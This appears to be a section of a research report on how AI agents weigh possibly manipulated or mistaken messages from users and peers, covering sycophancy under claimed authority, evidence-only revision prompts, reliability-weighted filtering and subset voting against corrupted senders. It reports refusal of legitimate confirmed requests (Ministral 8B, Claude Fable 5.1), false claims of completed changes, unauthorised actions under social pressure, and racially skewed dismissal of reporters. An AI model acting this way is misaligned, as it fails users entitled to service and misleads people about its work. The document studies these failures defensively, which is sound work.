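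The two smallest models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B changed the address without valid confirmation in 36 percent of the conversations in which the user claimed authority, but in at most 5 percent under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely made an unauthorised change, but it refused half of the confirmed users. In another fifth of the confirmed cases, it told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't. Counting only unauthorised changes would not reveal either of these problems with Ministral 8B.

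### An instruction to insist on evidence

An obvious remedy is to tell a receiver to change its mind only for good reasons. Basta and colleagues wrote an instruction to treat insistence, claimed expertise and appeals to other people's opinions as reasons to re-check an answer, but not to change it. If the user offered an argument or a fact, the model was to rework the problem and change its answer only if the argument held up. They compared this with a simple warning not to just agree with the user. Llama's results under claimed authority were:

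| Instruction | Gave in to wrong user | Gave in to right user | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Warning | 79% | 96% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Revise only on evidence | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Llama also stopped accepting most valid corrections, so the fall from 97 to 11 percent is less of a success than it looks. Compared with the warning, the evidence instruction left d′ almost unchanged and moved *c* by about two standard deviations. Some of the apparent gain over no instruction may also be an artefact, because Llama's original rates were too high to measure its discrimination properly.

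Whether the instruction helps depends on who is sending the messages. If 90 of 100 challenges are right, it raises Llama's mistakes from about 11 to about 57. If 90 are wrong, it lowers them from about 88 to about 16. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction helps only if more than about 41 percent of challenges are wrong, so it would do far more harm than good in a mostly honest team.

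With the same instruction, GPT-6 Luna conceded to wrong users who claimed authority 1 percent of the time, down from 7 percent, and to right users who claimed it 32 percent of the time, down from 61 percent. Ministral 3B conceded about as often with the instruction as without it. Of the three models tested with the instruction, only Llama became better at telling right users from wrong ones.

The model was instructed to ask for a reason when the user gave none, but the simulated user never answered. An honest person with a valid correction often could, so the test somewhat understated how well the instruction works.

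Other studies have found that prompts mainly move the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were written by AI, and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent. On average, this moved *c* by 1.19 and d′ by only 0.14. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), most attempts to protect models against misinformation changed their general scepticism more than their ability to recognise false claims. In one exception, a plain forewarning raised a model's AUC by 0.061, so a prompt can sometimes help a model use information it already has.

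### Ignoring a reporter who is usually right

A receiver can also filter out a sender without accusing it of anything. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, asked models to work out which of two urns of coloured chips somebody had drawn from. The model saw one chip itself and heard about another from a reporter who told the truth 80 percent of the time. The model wasn't told this figure, so it had to state how reliable it thought the reporter was.

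Suppose 80 percent of the chips in one urn are red and 80 percent of those in the other are blue. If the model sees a red chip directly, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of the mostly red urn. If a reporter names the colour correctly 80 percent of the time, the probability that it reports a red chip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the mostly red urn and 0.32 for the mostly blue one, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The report therefore provides 0.75 nats of evidence, slightly more than half the 1.39 nats from seeing the chip. Starting from even odds, four reports of separate red chips would raise the probability of the mostly red urn to about 95 percent.

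A model that rates the reporter's reliability at exactly 0.5 throws all of this away, because it then treats a true report and a false one as equally likely. Many models did so:

| Model | Ignored the report | Trusted it completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30–31% | 6–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33–39% | 59–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8–23% | 0–1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 2–7% |

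(The ranges cover low and high reasoning effort. A further model, Claude Fable 5.1, ignored the report in 27 percent of sessions and refused the task in 54 percent.)

Ignoring a report was distinct from strongly distrusting it. Models almost never gave ratings between 0.5 and 0.6, so they seem to have decided first whether to assess the reporter at all. Irrelevant descriptions affected this decision. At high reasoning effort, Luna ignored 46 percent of reporters described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white, often giving impartiality as the reason. It trusted the Black reporters it did assess slightly more than the white ones, so an audit that left out ignored reports would miss the disparity.

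A warning that the reports were "not always accurate" should have made a model trust the reporter slightly less. When Luna, at low reasoning effort, assessed the reporter, the warning lowered its average rating only from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of Black reporters it ignored rose from 34 to 72 percent, and the share of white reporters it ignored rose from 13 to 37 percent.

Feedback worked much better in a twelve-round version, in which Arnold and colleagues scored each rating and then showed the model whether the report had been true. Luna, Terra and Sonnet ignored most reporters at first but ended with average ratings between 0.74 and 0.80. Luna's updates followed Laplace's rule, which estimates reliability as (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* true reports out of *n*. The estimate is 0.5 with no record and 0.75 after eight true reports out of ten. Scoring without feedback did not help Luna,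 which kept its rating at 0.5 for all twelve rounds.

A receiver can rationally start at 0.5 with a complete stranger, and a manipulator could also spend twelve rounds earning trust. The waste comes from staying at 0.5 when the receiver could have learned more.

### Giving doubtful messages less weight

Excluding a flagged sender is the most drastic response, and it did measurable harm in one of BARD-MARL's traffic-light tests. A receiver can instead reduce a message's influence. ADMAC, the filter from *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), does this by giving each message a reliability weight. It avoids a hard cut-off because a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know, so the receiver can rarely be sure whether to trust it completely or ignore it.

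The receiver first scores each possible action using its own observations and memory. Each message *j* then adds its own list of action scores, multiplied by a weight *w*ⱼ between 0 and 1:

total scores = own scores + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (scores from message *j*).

The receiver chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to that action's total score. Suppose its own observations give equal scores to entering a corridor and taking a detour, and a warning at full weight adds 2 to the detour's score. The receiver then takes the detour 88 percent of the time at full weight, 60 percent at a weight of 0.2, and 50 percent at a weight of zero.

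A neural network sets the weights. Yu and colleagues trained it on a mixture of original and altered messages, and labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the receiver would have chosen had nobody altered any messages. An honest message could therefore be labelled unreliable, and an altered one reliable. This avoids having to judge intent and, in principle, avoids Herald's mistake of discarding altered messages that were still useful.

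In three tasks with five agents each, ADMAC performed best overall under four kinds of attack that were absent from its training. When there was no attack, the added structure did not noticeably reduce performance, and in a hunting task the team did slightly better than one using an ordinary communication method.

Filtering hurts honest senders when one of them has information that nobody else has. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such messages are hard to judge. If the warning about the corridor is true but gets a weight of 0.2, the receiver drives in 40 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent at full weight. That is still better than excluding the sender, which would raise the figure to 50 percent.

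### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues used random subsets of messages to look for hacked senders, but they mainly meant the subsets for a defence that doesn't rate messages. In that defence, the receiver works out what it would do based on each subset of a given size, then takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a number such as a speed.

Suppose a receiver gets eight messages and two of them are corrupted. There are 28 possible pairs of messages, and 15 of those contain no corrupted message. Because these clean pairs are a majority, the median speed must lie between speeds that clean pairs recommend, whatever the corrupted messages contain. In general, with *N* agents, *C* corrupted messages and subsets of size *k*, this guarantee requires

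(number of clean subsets) / (number of all subsets) = C(*N* − 1 − *C*, *k*) / C(*N* − 1, *k*) > ½,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Some *k* will always work if fewer than half of the messages are corrupted. For a choice between separate actions, such as left and right, the winner must get more votes than there are subsets containing a corrupted message. Some clean subset must then have voted for it.

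With 30 agents, three of them attackers, each receiver gets 29 messages and can use subsets of up to five. About 55 percent of five-message subsets contain no messages from attackers, but the share falls to 48 percent for subsets of six. If the receiver first identifies and removes one attacker, perhaps with the action-bias test, it can use subsets of eight and base each decision on more information.

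Removing the wrong sender breaks this guarantee, and the receiver cannot tell that it has been broken. If the receiver excludes an honest agent, believes that only two attackers remain and switches to subsets of eight, just 35 percent of the subsets will be clean.

The guarantee covers broken sensors as well as attackers, so the receiver doesn't have to judge intent. But every faulty sender counts toward the number of bad senders the guarantee can tolerate, as in the filter that Lee and colleagues designed for language models. If three of the 30 agents are attackers and another three have badly faulty sensors, the largest safe subset shrinks from five messages to two.

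In tests by Sun and colleagues, teams of nine and ten agents using subsets of two messages did about as well with one or two corrupted messages as with none. They also found that smaller subsets reduced the reward when nobody attacked. Computing a vote for every subset can also take a lot of computation, since 29 messages have 118,755 subsets of five. The receiver can instead sample some of the subsets and accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

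Yu and colleagues found that this method performed badly in their own tasks when there was no attack. They blame its reliance on consensus, which stops an agent from using information that only one teammate has. If one robot in 29 has seen a collapsed shelf, only about 17 percent of subsets of five include its warning, so the warning will normally lose the vote. Team size may also help explain why the two sets of results differ. In a team of five, each agent receives only four messages, and the guarantee against one attacker then allows subsets of just one message.

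### Asking for something the receiver can check

Weights and votes use messages as they arrive, but a receiver can also ask for more, such as a photograph of the blocked corridor or the reasoning behind an answer. If the evidence is sound, the receiver can use it whatever the sender's motives. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) provides some support for asking for more than a bare answer. In debates among four language-model agents, advice aimed at a particular peer made the agents more selective about when to revise their answers, not just more likely to revise.

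Checking can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it takes time. Suppose a teammate tells a robot that a corridor is clear. The robot loses 100 units if it drives into a blocked corridor, 10 if it takes a needless detour, and 2 if it checks, which settles the question. If the message is false with probability *p*, the robot loses 100*p* units on average by believing it and 10(1 − *p*) by rejecting it, so it should check whenever *p* is between 2 and 80 percent. If its teammates are all honest but wrong 20 percent of the time, the robot loses an average of 20 units by believing a message, 8 by rejecting it, and 2 by checking. If they were wrong less than 2 percent of the time, it would do better to believe them without checking.

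The receiver has to be able to check the evidence. The citations in the study by Basta and colleagues looked like evidence, but they mostly made the models easier to mislead. Even genuine evidence can mislead if the sender picks only what suits it.

Some honest senders can't provide evidence. For example, a robot with a broken camera can't photograph a shelf it bumped into. Suppose honest robots can supply a photograph 70 percent of the time and manipulators 10 percent of the time. A missing photograph then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, the same as a wrong answer to an important question in the earlier example. It is therefore an equally weak reason to exclude a sender when manipulators are rare.
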